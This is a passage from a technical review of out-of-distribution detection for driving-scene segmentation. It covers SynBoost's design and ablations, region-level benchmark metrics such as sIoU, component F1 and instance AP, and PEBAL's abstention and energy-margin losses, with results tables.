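D is close to 0 when one class has nearly all the probability and close to 1 when the top two classes are almost equally probable. For the three invented pixels in the first section, D is 0.0008 for the clear road pixel, with logits (10, 2, 1), 0.80 for the pixel that fits no class, with logits (2, 1.5, 1), and 0.90 for the border pixel, with logits (10, 9.8, 1). The softmax distance therefore ranks the border pixel above the one that fits no class, while entropy ranks them in the opposite order. Unlike maximum logit and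 free energy, neither measure depends on the overall level of the logits.

The third measure, the perceptual difference, compares the photograph with the generated image. VGG processes both, and SynBoost adds up the differences between their features. For a pixel x of the photograph and the matching pixel r of the generated image,

V(x, r) = Σ (1/M_i) ‖F_i(x) − F_i(r)‖₁, where the sum runs over the layers i of VGG.

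F_i stands for the features in layer i, M_i for the number of elements in that layer, and ‖·‖₁ for the sum of absolute differences. Dividing by M_i keeps large layers from dominating. VGG features respond to content and structure more than to exact colour, so V should be smaller when the generated image shows a blue car instead of a red one than when it shows road instead of a box. SynBoost scales all three measures to the range 0 to 1.

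The dissimilarity network, SynBoost's version of the discrepancy network, receives the photograph, the generated image, the label map and the three uncertainty maps. It extracts features from them at four resolutions and fuses them at each one in two steps:

1. It stacks the features of the photograph, the generated image and the label map, and mixes them with a 1×1 convolution, which computes weighted sums of the features at each position separately.
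2. It correlates the result, position by position, with the features of the uncertainty maps.

Di Biase and colleagues intend the second step to direct the network's attention to uncertain areas. A box that the segmentation network confidently labels as road can still stand out, because the perceptual difference is one of the maps used in this step. A decoder then combines the four resolutions into one anomaly map. It receives the label map again so that the label information is not gradually lost.

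To save memory and time, the dissimilarity network works at 512 by 256 pixels, a quarter of the original width and height. The average unknown object in the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images covers 0.13% of the picture, or about 2,700 pixels at full size and 170 at the reduced size. Each output pixel covers a 4 by 4 block of the photograph, which limits how exactly the network can trace an outline. Di Biase and colleagues list small objects among SynBoost's common failures, along with objects that blend into the background and scenes that do not look like a city.

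The final score is a weighted average of four maps:

score = w₁ × (dissimilarity output) + w₂ × H + w₃ × D + w₄ × V

Di Biase and colleagues chose the weights by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. They call this last step the ensemble. The uncertainty measures affect the score twice, once through the dissimilarity network and once directly.

### Swapped labels and void regions

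SynBoost keeps the label swapping of Lis and colleagues for its training examples, but Di Biase and colleagues point out three gaps in that method. It only imitates objects that are entirely misclassified as another class. It uses correct label maps with a few changes, but in use the network receives predicted maps with all their small errors. It also teaches the network nothing about uncertainty, because a car relabelled "vegetation" is still an ordinary car in the photograph, and the segmentation network recognises it with low entropy.

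SynBoost therefore adds a second source of training examples, the void regions of Cityscapes, which it treats as anomalies. The segmentation network had no correct label to learn for these regions, so its predictions there include all three kinds of failure, and its uncertainty is usually high. The label maps for these examples are predicted by the network, as they are when the method is later used.

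SynBoost trains on outliers. Di Biase and colleagues concede that adding void objects loses "the benefit of not requiring OoD data during training", where OoD means out-of-distribution, but they maintain that the method still generalises to unseen objects. Tian and colleagues later listed SynBoost's void regions as a form of outlier exposure, and Chan and colleagues marked the method in their benchmark as requiring outlier data. The void label covers animals, and Fishyscapes Static contains cows, so some kinds of object may occur in both training and testing even though the individual objects differ.

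Void regions failed badly as training outliers for Meta-OoD but help SynBoost a great deal. This may be because the two methods use them to train different tasks. Meta-OoD trained its segmentation network to make uncertain class predictions on void regions, many of which look like ordinary street. SynBoost's dissimilarity network can instead learn to detect mismatches between the labels and the photograph, which may generalize better to new objects. SynBoost also trains on examples with swapped labels, which could also explain the difference. No experiment separates these explanations.

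Label swapping requires the outline of each individual object, and the second source requires a void class. The StreetHazards training data has neither, so Di Biase and colleagues could not test SynBoost on it.

### Results on Fishyscapes

For a fair baseline, Di Biase and colleagues rebuilt image resynthesis with SynBoost's segmentation and generation networks. The rebuilt version, Image Resynthesis++, did better on the tests first used for the original, raising the area under the ROC curve on LostAndFound from 0.82 to 0.93.

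The table shows each method's AP and FPR95, in that order, on the hidden Fishyscapes test images, and the mean IoU of its segmentation on Cityscapes, all as percentages. Embedding density, Blum and colleagues' detector, estimates how typical a network's features are. Bayesian DeepLab uses Monte Carlo dropout, and Dirichlet DeepLab learns to predict a spread of possible class probabilities for each pixel.

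| Method | Retrains the segmentation network | Lost & Found | Static | Web, October 2020 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | no | 2.93 / 44.83 | 15.41 / 39.75 | 16.61 / 39.79 | 80.3 |
| Embedding density | no | 4.65 / 24.36 | 62.14 / 17.43 | 29.16 / 38.80 | 80.3 |
| Image Resynthesis++ | no | 5.70 / 48.05 | 29.60 / 27.13 | 12.46 / 51.29 | 83.5 |
| SynBoost | no | 43.22 / 15.79 | 72.59 / 18.75 | 61.31 / 18.89 | 83.5 |
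| Bayesian DeepLab | yes | 9.81 / 38.46 | 48.70 / 15.50 | 35.80 / 25.67 | 73.8 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | yes | 34.28 / 47.43 | 31.30 / 84.60 | 30.02 / 76.62 | 70.5 |
| Outlier head | yes | 30.92 / 22.18 | 84.02 / 10.34 | 63.99 / 18.79 | 77.3 |

SynBoost has the best AP and FPR95 on the real images of Lost & Found. Its AP there is more than seven times that of Image Resynthesis++, which uses the same two largest networks. The outlier head does better than SynBoost on the blended objects of Static and Web. Di Biase and colleagues describe SynBoost as the only method in the top two on every test set. This is true for AP, but three other methods have a lower FPR95 on Static.

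They also conclude that good detection doesn't have to reduce segmentation accuracy. SynBoost doesn't reduce it because it never changes its segmentation network. The mean IoU column is weaker evidence that the other methods did reduce accuracy, because they use different segmentation networks.

Even the best FPR95 leaves many false alarms. If the test images resemble the validation images, in which 81% of the pixels are inliers that count in the evaluation, SynBoost at 95% recall wrongly flags about 270,000 pixels of a 2048 by 1024 image, while the outliers in an average image cover about 4,800 pixels.

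The scores also vary between samples of the same recordings. On the 100 public validation images of Lost & Found, SynBoost reached an AP of 55.1% and an FPR95 of 39.6%, compared with 43.2% and 15.8% on the 275 hidden ones. Chan and colleagues got 64.9% and 30.9% in their own run on the validation images, so a difference of a few points between two methods on this set means little.

### Missed pixels and overconfidence

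Di Biase and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing the parts one after another and training every version five times from different random starting weights. The figures are means and standard deviations, in percent, on the validation images.

| Version | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SynBoost | 55 ± 5 | 40 ± 5 | 62 ± 5 | 26 ± 1 |
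| Without the ensemble | 58 ± 9 | 66 ± 8 | 57 ± 6 | 41 ± 12 |
| Without uncertainty maps | 39 ± 9 | 64 ± 10 | 38 ± 8 | 51 ± 4 |
| Without uncertainty maps and new training data | 15 ± 5 | 63 ± 12 | 14 ± 4 | 57 ± 11 |
| Image Resynthesis++ | 6 ± 1 | 48 ± 12 | 8 ± 1 | 63 ± 18 |

The new training data raises AP the most, by 24 points on both sets. Feeding the uncertainty maps to the dissimilarity network adds another 19. Neither change lowers FPR95 on Lost & Found much, and it stays between 63% and 66% in all versions without the ensemble. The ensemble's weighted average lowers it to 40%, while AP falls from 58% to 55%, which is well within the variation between runs.

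Di Biase and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, meaning that the dissimilarity network gives extreme scores even when it is wrong. This can make FPR95 much worse while barely changing AP. In the invented example here, the network finds most of a box but misses one corner. The last column averages the other two with equal weights.

| Pixel | Dissimilarity network | Entropy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
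| Missed corner of the box | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Open road | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Edge between road and sidewalk | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The dissimilarity network alone ranks the corner below the open road, so a threshold low enough to catch it also flags the whole road. If more than 5% of all outlier pixels are like this corner, FPR95 is very high. AP falls much less, because it averages precision over all levels of recall and the rest of the box still ranks near the top. Averaging lifts the corner above the road, and FPR95 improves because the many road pixels are no longer flagged along with it. Averaging also raises the edge to 0.37, which can put it above parts of the box with high dissimilarity but low entropy, such as a part with scores of 0.60 and 0.10, which average 0.35. This lowers precision somewhat and may explain why AP on Lost & Found does not rise.

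"Overconfidence" is a slightly misleading name for the problem, because FPR95 depends only on the order of the pixels' scores. Exaggerating every score without changing that order would leave FPR95 unchanged. The ablation shows that the dissimilarity network ranks a sizeable share of outlier pixels among the most ordinary ones. The average can correct these rankings only where the entropy, the softmax distance or the perceptual difference is high.

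Di Biase and colleagues also tried learning the four weights together with the dissimilarity network instead of finding them by grid search. They expected a better AP, and on Lost & Found it rose from 55.1% to 59.6%, but FPR95 also rose, from 39.6% to 58.6%. On Static, AP hardly changed and FPR95 rose from 25.6% to 37.3%. Training probably shifts weight towards the dissimilarity network because it fits the training examples well, and those examples do not contain the objects it will later miss. For use in a car, they kept the grid-search weights.

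The ensemble raises AP on Static from 57% to 62%. Di Biase and colleagues attribute this to the blended objects, because uncertainty measures detect their overlay more easily. The gain may therefore come partly from detecting traces of editing. The ensemble more clearly improves stability, reducing the standard deviation of FPR95 across the five runs on Static from 12 points to 1.

### Dependence on the segmentation network

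SynBoost's three cases all involve missed objects. *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (Cen, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) focuses more on false alarms on hard inliers, which are known objects that the segmentation network labels badly. A blurred cyclist with patchwork labels has high entropy, and the image generated from those labels will not resemble the cyclist either. Both signals rise, so combining them does not help. The paper adds that flaws and style changes in the generated image can degrade detection, and that SynBoost keeps the weaknesses of both methods it combines. Its method trains a second network to imitate the segmentation network's features on street scenes. The two networks' features should still roughly match on a hard inlier but not on an unknown object.

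Tian and colleagues object that reconstruction methods depend on accurate segmentation and need an extra network that is hard to train and slow to run. SynBoost takes about 1.5 seconds per image on a 2017 graphics card, but the segmentation network accounts for 1.26 of those seconds. A lighter version with faster segmentation and generation networks takes 0.175 seconds, but its AP falls from 55.1% to 36.0% on the Lost & Found validation images and from 61.5% to 33.4% on Static. The drop supports the objection about segmentation accuracy, although it can't be attributed to segmentation alone because the lighter version also changes the generator.

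They also note that the dissimilarity network needs retraining whenever the segmentation network changes. Di Biase and colleagues present SynBoost as a wrapper that fits around any trained segmentation network with a softmax output, but they had to retrain the dissimilarity network for the lighter version. A manufacturer that updates its segmentation network would have to repeat this training, and probably the search for the ensemble weights. This objection is weaker when SynBoost is compared with PEBAL, which modifies the last block of the segmentation network and so also needs new training after an update.

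Liu and colleagues, who introduced RPL, argue that segmentation errors introduce "confirmation bias" into SynBoost's training and make it generalise poorly. They prefer the network's intermediate features, which hold more information than its final output. They do not isolate the effect in an experiment.

Generating the comparison image without labels also avoids this dependence. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) cut out patches of road and fill them from the surroundings with a general-purpose inpainting network. This erases an object such as a box but reproduces a road surface such as gravel. A discrepancy network, trained on Cityscapes objects pasted onto the road, then compares the original image with the inpainted one. The method requires the location of the road and detects objects only there.

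The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark allows a comparison on more varied scenes. The figures from Chan and colleagues are again AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 / 25.9 | 37.2 / 4.7 |
| Road inpainting | not tested | 52.6 / 47.1 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 / 61.9 | 70.3 / 3.1 |

SynBoost is clearly the best of the three on the road surfaces of RoadObstacle21, even though inpainting was designed for that task. On RoadAnomaly21, which has web images from around the world, SynBoost's AP is only slightly higher than the 2019 method's, and its FPR95 is more than twice as high. Its component F1, which scores connected regions instead of pixels, is slightly lower, at 11.5% against 12.9%. The RoadAnomaly21 result fits the complaint about poor generalisation, but the RoadObstacle21 result, on a dataset that includes snow and night scenes,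 does not.

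## 2021: Measuring whether objects are found, not only pixels

On RoadAnomaly21, the same SynBoost score maps get an AP of 56.4% and a component F1 of 11.5%, so a detector can do fairly well on pixel metrics and still do badly on region metrics.

### How one large object can hide twenty small ones

Suppose a small test set contains one cow of 200,000 pixels and 20 boxes of 500 pixels each. A detector scores every cow pixel above everything else in the images but gives the boxes the same scores as the road. The cow makes up 95.2% of all outlier pixels, so the threshold that catches 95% of them flags only cow pixels. FPR95 is therefore zero and AP is above 95%, although the detector has found only one of the 21 objects.

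Region sizes vary even more in real test sets. The true regions in RoadAnomaly21 run from 122 to 883,319 pixels, so the largest region counts as much as about 7,200 of the smallest in a pixel metric. In RoadObstacle21 they run from 18 to 77,435 pixels.

Chan and colleagues argue that a driving system has to detect every anomalous region, whatever its size. They decided against using the usual object detection metrics, which count individual objects, for SegmentMeIfYouCan's region scores. They consider it more important for a car to identify anomalous areas than to count the objects in them.

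### sIoU, PPV and component F1

A component is a connected region of flagged pixels, or of true outlier pixels. Pixels that touch only at a corner count as connected. For a true component k, let P(k) be all the pixels of every predicted component that overlaps k, and let A(k) be the pixels of all the other true components. The adjusted intersection over union is

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P(k)| / |(k ∪ P(k)) \ A(k)|

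where the vertical bars stand for a number of pixels and the backslash means "leaving out". It differs from ordinary IoU in two ways. P(k) pools all the predicted pieces, so an object found in several pieces gets credit for their total area. Leaving out A(k) means that when one mask covers two neighbouring objects, the score for each object does not suffer from the pixels on the other. In an example from Chan and colleagues, one predicted region covers two objects that lie close together. Its ordinary IoU is 68% with one and 22% with the other, while the sIoU values are 87% and 68%.

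Since sIoU exists only for true components, it cannot register a false alarm in an empty part of the road. For this, Chan and colleagues use the positive predictive value, or PPV, of each predicted component p. With T(p) for all the pixels of the true components that p overlaps,

PPV(p) = |p ∩ T(p)| / |p|

This is the share of the predicted region that really consists of outlier pixels. It is zero for a region that overlaps no object.

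A threshold τ then turns both measures into counts. A true component is found if its sIoU is above τ and missed otherwise. A predicted component is false if its PPV is τ or less. The three counts give

F1(τ) = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false)

The benchmark averages F1(τ) over eleven values of τ, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. This average is the component F1.

This test is much stricter than the one used for Meta-OoD's region classifier, where a single shared pixel was enough for a hit. An object also counts as missed if the mask over it is far too large, even if the detector flagged all of the object's pixels.

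If the predicted mask of an object breaks into four pieces, they still count as one found object, but a false alarm in four pieces counts as four false regions. Chan and colleagues also report the mean PPV over all predicted components, which can rise when a correct mask breaks up. For example, one correct mask and one false region have a mean PPV of 0.5, but if the correct mask splits into four correct pieces, the mean rises to 0.8.

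### The default route from scores to masks

These measures need a mask, but most methods produce only a score map, so the benchmark includes a default procedure for making one. It first picks the threshold with the highest pixel F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It then deletes predicted components smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track or 50 pixels on the obstacle track. Chan and colleagues encourage teams to submit their own masks instead.

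This threshold depends on the test labels, which a car does not have, so the default procedure gives a favourable estimate of a method's performance. Chan and colleagues also set the size limits using what they knew about the true objects.

Large objects dominate the pixel F1, so a threshold chosen using it might miss small objects that another threshold would find. Chan and colleagues varied the threshold for six methods and found that it made little difference to the component F1. On RoadObstacle21, SynBoost was already at its peak, while maximum softmax probability was 4.1 points short of its best, the largest gap. Maximised entropy was 2.8 points short on RoadAnomaly21.

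The size limits are harder to defend. Chan and colleagues say they chose the limits, 500 and 50 pixels, to match the smallest true components, but those have only 122 and 18 pixels. The 500-pixel limit would delete even an exact mask of the 122-pixel object. A 500-pixel region containing the object would be kept, but its sIoU would be at most 0.24, below the lowest value of τ, unless the region also covered a neighbouring object. The default route can therefore almost never find this object, however good the score map is.

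### Instance AP

Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OoDIS*, reject the pixel metrics because they favour large objects, and sIoU because it groups objects together. They argue that tracking and navigation need objects to be identified individually. For example, a herd of cows may form one connected region in the image, but each cow can move in a different direction.

OoDIS therefore relabelled the test sets object by object. The 262 components of RoadAnomaly21 became 739 objects, largely because some images show flocks with dozens of sheep. For RoadObstacle21, OoDIS reports a rise from 388 to 557. Part of that rise probably comes from additional images, since OoDIS uses 412 images from this track and the count of 388 was based on 327.

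Nekrasov and colleagues' main measure is instance average precision (AP), which is standard for segmenting individual objects. The detector must output separate masks, each with a confidence. A mask is correct if its ordinary IoU with a true object reaches a given threshold, and each object can be matched only once. Adding masks in order of decreasing confidence gives a curve of precision against recall, counted in objects. Instance AP is the area under this curve, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. AP50 uses only the 0.50 threshold. They changed the standard procedure slightly so that objects as small as 10 pixels count.

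Instance AP is therefore a hard test for the detectors described so far. Their score maps don't separate objects or give each one a confidence, so something else has to do both. The first three methods on OoDIS were all designed to output separate objects, and even the best of them averaged only 25%.

### One object and two bad masks

A hypothetical example shows how differently these measures treat the same mistakes. The only unknown object in an image covers 10,000 pixels. Detector A flags four separate pieces of the object, each 1,500 pixels, and nothing outside it. Detector B flags a single region of 30,000 pixels that contains the whole object.

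| Measure | A: four correct pieces | B: one region three times too large |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel recall | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Pixel precision | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| sIoU of the object | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| PPV of each predicted region | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Component F1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary IoU of each region | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Instance AP | 0 | 0 |

For A, the sIoU of 0.60 is above seven of the eleven values of τ. F1(τ) is 1 at those seven and 0 at the other four, so the average is 7/11, or 0.64. For B, the object counts as found only when τ is 0.25 or 0.30, so the average is 2/11. At the nine higher values, the object counts as missed and the predicted region counts as false.

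Component F1 penalizes A only for the 4,000 pixels it left out, not for the breaks. If A's four pieces together covered 95% of the object, component F1 would be 1, but instance AP would still be zero because no piece would cover close to half of the object. Both measures are low for B. Component F1 is therefore a poor indicator of fragmented masks but a good indicator of over-inclusive ones, while instance AP drops for both.

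Merged objects also get very different scores under sIoU and instance AP. If one mask neatly covers two sheep of equal size standing side by side, sIoU is close to 1. The mask's ordinary IoU with each sheep is about 0.5, so under instance AP it can match at most one sheep, and neither at higher IoU thresholds.

On the anomaly track, the default route's size filter deletes small fragments. If A had flagged fifteen pieces of 400 pixels instead of four of 1,500, the flagged area would be the same, but the filter would delete every piece and the object would count as missed.

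The more useful measure depends on what the car does with the mask. For braking, four pieces of a pallet are about as good as a whole pallet, and component F1 fits this case well. A tracker, however, may follow each piece as a separate obstacle, in which case the splits matter. Component F1 arguably penalizes B too heavily, since a car that brakes for an over-large region has not missed the object inside it.

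### Results on the two tracks

Chan and colleagues evaluated eleven methods using the default route. ODIN computes the maximum softmax probability after rescaling the logits and slightly changing the input image. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a pixel's features lie from the typical features of the nearest known class. The void classifier learns the void regions of Cityscapes as an extra class. Maximised entropy uses the retrained network from Meta-OoD without the region classifier. The table omits Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of networks, which each had a component F1 below 5% on both tracks. AP and F1 are in percent, and the counts of missed objects and false regions are for τ = 0.5.

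| Method | RoadAnomaly21: AP | Component F1 | Missed (of 262) / false | RoadObstacle21: AP | Component F1 | Missed (of 388) / false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 5.9 | 233 / 714 | 15.7 | 6.9 | 326 / 1,503 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 6.0 | 226 / 985 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 312 / 1,079 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0 | 2.9 | 241 / 1,478 | 20.9 | 5.5 | 352 / 1,104 |
| Void classifier | 36.8 | 7.6 | 219 / 845 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 365 / 350 |
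| Embedding density | 37.5 | 9.2 | 176 / 1,485 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 244 / 11,037 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 12.9 | 153 / 1,225 | 37.2 | 9.5 | 334 / 773 |
| Road inpainting | – | – | – | 52.6 | 40.2 | 131 / 586 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 11.5 | 178 / 1,114 | 70.3 | 40.4 | 185 / 363 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 34.5 | 115 / 421 | 85.1 | 54.2 | 177 / 158 |

Maximised entropy is clearly the best on both tracks by either measure. It is built on the same type of segmentation network as SynBoost, so a stronger network does not explain its lead.

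Component F1 is far lower than AP for every competitive method. Pixel F1 is a fairer comparison because it uses the same threshold as component F1. On RoadAnomaly21, SynBoost's pixel F1 is 58.0%, about five times its component F1. Its main problem is false regions, about eleven per image at τ = 0.5. Nearly all of them have a PPV of 0.25 or less, so they are mostly or entirely background, not slightly oversized masks of real objects. Without them, component F1 at τ = 0.5 would rise from 11.5% to 49%.

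The counts also show why sIoU is not enough on its own. On RoadObstacle21, embedding density finds 144 obstacles while image resynthesis finds 54, and its mean sIoU is twice as high. It does this by flagging so much of the road that it also produces over 11,000 false regions in 327 images.

### Where AP and component F1 disagree

The two measures mostly give different rankings below first place. On RoadAnomaly21, image resynthesis scores slightly higher than SynBoost in component F1 because it finds 25 more objects at τ = 0.5, which outweighs its 111 additional false regions. On RoadObstacle21, SynBoost leads road inpainting by almost 18 points of AP but by only 0.2 points of component F1. Inpainting finds 54 more obstacles and produces 223 more false regions. Image resynthesis beats ODIN on RoadObstacle21 by 16 points of AP but trails it by half a point of component F1.

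Chan and colleagues also scored the methods on the LostAndFound test images without known classes, which contain 1,709 true components. Road inpainting has the highest AP (83.0%), followed by SynBoost (81.8%) and maximised entropy (77.9%). Inpainting also leads by component F1 (56.9%), but maximised entropy is second (55.0%) and SynBoost third (53.0%). ODIN ranks seventh by AP and fourth by component F1.

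SynBoost falls behind on LostAndFound because its masks are less exact. Only 42% of the objects it finds at τ = 0.5 still count as found at τ = 0.75, compared with 64% for maximised entropy and 78% for inpainting. Its number of false regions rises by 206 between these two values, compared with about 80 for each of the other methods. Each of these 206 extra regions is between a quarter and a half background, so SynBoost's masks often extend past the edges of real objects.

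The low resolution of SynBoost's dissimilarity network may be the cause. An average obstacle in this test set covers about 1,700 pixels, which is roughly 10 by 10 pixels at a quarter of the original width and height. A mask that is one pixel too wide on every side would measure 12 by 12. Its sIoU and PPV would both be 0.69, so it would pass at τ = 0.5 but fail at τ = 0.75. No experiment in the benchmark tests this explanation.

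Some of the ranking depends on the size filter. The table gives component F1 in percent, with the filter and then without it.

| Method | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | 40.2 / 9.3 | 56.9 / 25.2 |
| SynBoost | 40.4 / 19.2 | 53.0 / 47.7 |
| Maximised entropy | 54.2 / 30.3 | 55.0 / 32.7 |

Without the filter, SynBoost moves from last to first of the three on LostAndFound. The number of missed objects hardly changes, but the number of false regions at τ = 0.5 rises from 646 to 4,852 for inpainting and only from 230 to 535 for SynBoost. Inpainting produces many more specks, which the filter removes. A car could apply such a filter too, so filtering does not make the results unrealistic. But a lead of two or four points in component F1 may come from the filter as much as from the anomaly score.

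The filter can also remove correctly detected objects. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, where the limit is 500 pixels, it cuts SynBoost's false regions from 723 to 62 and raises its component F1 from 13.3% to 38.0%, but it also increases missed objects from 97 to 107, out of 165. Small objects are the hardest to find. When Chan and colleagues grouped the true components by size, mean sIoU rose with size on both tracks, and the objects in which a method flagged no pixels were mostly small.

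## 2022: PEBAL learns an extra class for pixels that fit no known class

Meta-OoD's retrained network beat SynBoost on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, which suggests that it helps to change how the segmentation network itself responds to unfamiliar objects. PEBAL, which Tian and colleagues presented at ECCV 2022, also changes this response, but it adds a twentieth class for pixels that fit none of the 19 known classes and trains the free energy directly instead of the entropy.

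### Choosing not to answer, at a price

Abstention learning lets a classifier decline to pick a known class. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, modelled it on a horse race. A gambler splits some money among m horses and may hold part of it back. The winning horse pays o times the stake on it, the reserve keeps its value, and the other stakes are lost. In the same way, a classifier splits its probability among m known classes and one extra class. If y is the true class, the gambler ends with o × p(y) + p(extra) for each unit of money, and training maximises the logarithm of this amount. Dividing by o changes the objective only by a constant and gives the loss

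−log( p(y) + p(extra) / o )

Ordinary cross-entropy is −log p(y). The new loss also gives partial credit for probability placed on the extra class, and o determines how much. At o = 2, that probability counts half as much as probability placed on the correct class.

In *Deep Gamblers*, Liu and colleagues prove that the payoff matters only between 1 and m, the number of horses. Below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the gambler should bet nothing. Above m, the gambler should bet everything, because splitting the money equally across all the horses makes a profit whichever one wins. One of their models used a payoff of 2.6.

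Their method needs no outliers in training. In a small experiment, they trained a network to separate two overlapping clusters of points and then tested it with a third cluster, far from both. As they lowered the threshold for rejecting points, the network rejected the third cluster about as early as points on the border between the first two. An entropy score rejected it only after most other points. They argue that the main benefit comes from the better internal features that the loss produces, rather than from the extra class's score. PEBAL fits this view, since its final score does not use the extra class's probability.

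### The penalty for each pixel

PEBAL applies the same loss to every pixel but replaces the fixed price with a penalty a that depends on the pixel:

abstention loss = −log( p(y) + p(extra) / a ), with a = E²

Here E is the free energy, computed only from the logits of the 19 known classes. A familiar pixel has a very negative energy, so its penalty is large and abstaining reduces the loss only slightly. An unfamiliar pixel has an energy closer to zero, so its penalty is smaller and abstaining reduces the loss more. Tian and colleagues argue that a single penalty can't suit a whole street scene, because a small distant object may need a different penalty from a large near one, and the edge of an object may need a different penalty from its centre.

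The PEBAL paper prints the formula with the symbol for logits where the version above has p. These values can't be logits, because logits can be negative and a negative number has no real logarithm. *Deep Gamblers* defines the loss over softmax probabilities, and so does the summary of it in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). PEBAL's loss makes sense only with softmax probabilities over all 20 classes.

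The energy loss described below pushes the energy to −12 or less on inlier pixels and to −6 or more on outlier pixels. The penalty is 144 at an energy of −12 and 36 at −6. The table shows the effect of each penalty on an inlier pixel with a probability of 0.4 for its true class and 0.5 for the extra class. The last two columns give the slope of the loss with respect to each logit, with the penalty held fixed. Training raises a logit with a negative slope and lowers one with a positive slope.

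| Free energy | Penalty | Loss | Slope, true class | Slope, extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no credit for abstaining | – | 0.92 | −0.60 | +0.50 |
| −12 | 144 | 0.91 | −0.59 | +0.49 |
| −6 | 36 | 0.88 | −0.57 | +0.47 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

At both margins, the loss is nearly the same as ordinary cross-entropy with 20 classes. Cutting the penalty to a quarter of its value lowers the loss by only 0.03, and training still pushes the extra class's probability down almost as strongly. The loss falls to 0.11 only if the penalty drops to 1, which requires an energy of −1.

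More generally, the extra logit of an inlier pixel rises only if the true class holds less than 1/a of the probability given to the known classes. That is under 3% at a penalty of 36, so the network would have to be badly wrong about the pixel. The result from *Deep Gamblers* also implies that, with 19 classes, abstaining is pointless when the penalty is above 19, and both 36 and 144 are well above that. The penalty would fall below 19 only if the energy were higher than about −4.4.

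The calculation is less certain for pasted pixels, which have no true class. Tian and colleagues set all 20 labels to 1 for such a pixel, but the printed loss does not show how to combine them. If it adds one term per label, the loss is lowest when the extra class has about 6% of the probability at a penalty of 144 and 11% at 36. Full abstention would be the best output only at a penalty of 20 or less. Pasted pixels can reach energies that give such a penalty, but the energy loss does not push them above −6.

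Oddly, the penalty also rises again once the energy is positive. It is a square, so an energy of +6 gets the same penalty as −6. The adaptive penalty probably has much less effect than its place in the method's name suggests, unless many pasted pixels end up with energies near zero.

### Energy margins

The second loss works on the free energy alone:

- for an inlier pixel: max(0, E + 12)²
- for an outlier pixel: max(0, −6 − E)²

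An inlier pixel with an energy of −10 therefore adds 4 to the loss, as does an outlier pixel with an energy of −8. Pixels on the right side of their margin add nothing. The loss comes from the 2020 paper that proposed free energy as an anomaly score, and Tian and colleagues apply it to individual pixels.

The margins constrain the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy does not. The border pixel from the first section, with logits (10, 9.8, 1), has an energy of −10.6 and a margin loss of about 2 as an inlier. Training therefore lowers its energy a little further, even though the logits for road and sidewalk are nearly equal. The pixel with logits (2, 1.5, 1) has an energy of −2.7, so its margin loss would be zero as an outlier and about 87 as an inlier.

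The last two terms of the training loss are small. The first, with a weight of 0.0005, penalizes differences in energy between each pixel and its horizontal and vertical neighbours, because the neighbours of an anomalous pixel are usually anomalous too. The second, with a weight of 0.000003, penalizes the absolute value of the energy. Tian and colleagues include it to keep anomalous pixels rare, but as printed it has the opposite effect, though its weight is so small that this hardly matters. Energies are normally negative, so shrinking their absolute value raises them, and a higher energy means a more anomalous pixel.

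### Pasted objects and the final score

Tian and colleagues make training images with a method they call AnomalyMix, which cuts objects out of COCO photographs along their labelled outlines, pastes them into Cityscapes scenes, and gives their pixels the extra class. They exclude COCO images that contain Cityscapes classes or objects from their validation and test sets, then draw 297 of the rest at random, the same number that Chan and colleagues used for Meta-OoD. Because an object can be transformed and placed anywhere, these photographs yield a practically unlimited supply of scenes.

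PEBAL trains only the last block of the segmentation network, which has 1.3 million parameters, for 20 epochs. It can therefore only recombine features that the fixed earlier layers already compute, which limits both the harm to segmentation of known classes and what the detector can learn.

After training, PEBAL computes each pixel's anomaly score as its free energy over the 19 known classes. It then applies Gaussian smoothing, which averages each score with those around it and gives nearer pixels more weight. The extra class is used only during training. The free energy formula is the same as for the untrained score in the first section, so any difference in accuracy comes from the retrained block and the smoothing.

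### Results with two networks

On the LostAndFound test images, PEBAL reached an AP of 78.29% and an FPR95 of 0.81%, compared with 66.37% and 15.69% for untrained free energy from the same network, 71.23% and 5.95% for Meta-OoD, and 70.43% and 4.89% for SynBoost. The fall in FPR95 is more impressive than the gain in AP. If about 15% of the image counts as inlier road, as in the filtered version of this test set, the untrained score wrongly flags around 50,000 pixels per image at 95% recall, and PEBAL around 2,600. PEBAL's false positives would then cover about the same area as the obstacles, so nearly half of the pixels it flags would be correct.

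The reported figures are slightly optimistic. The supplement links the AP of 78.29% to an energy loss weight of 0.01, but the main text gives the weight as 0.1, for which AP was 77.15%. The text also gives an FPR95 of 1.03%, while the table has 0.81%. With other margins, AP on the test images themselves ranged from 76.9% to 78.3%, so the headline result is at the top of the range. PEBAL's lead over the older methods is larger than any of these differences.

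The next table shows results on the Fishyscapes validation images and RoadAnomaly for two segmentation networks: WideResNet38, the large Nvidia network used for Meta-OoD, and the smaller ResNet101. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Network | Method | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Fishyscapes Static | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet38 | Untrained free energy | 16.1 / 41.8 | 41.7 / 17.8 | 19.5 / 70.2 |
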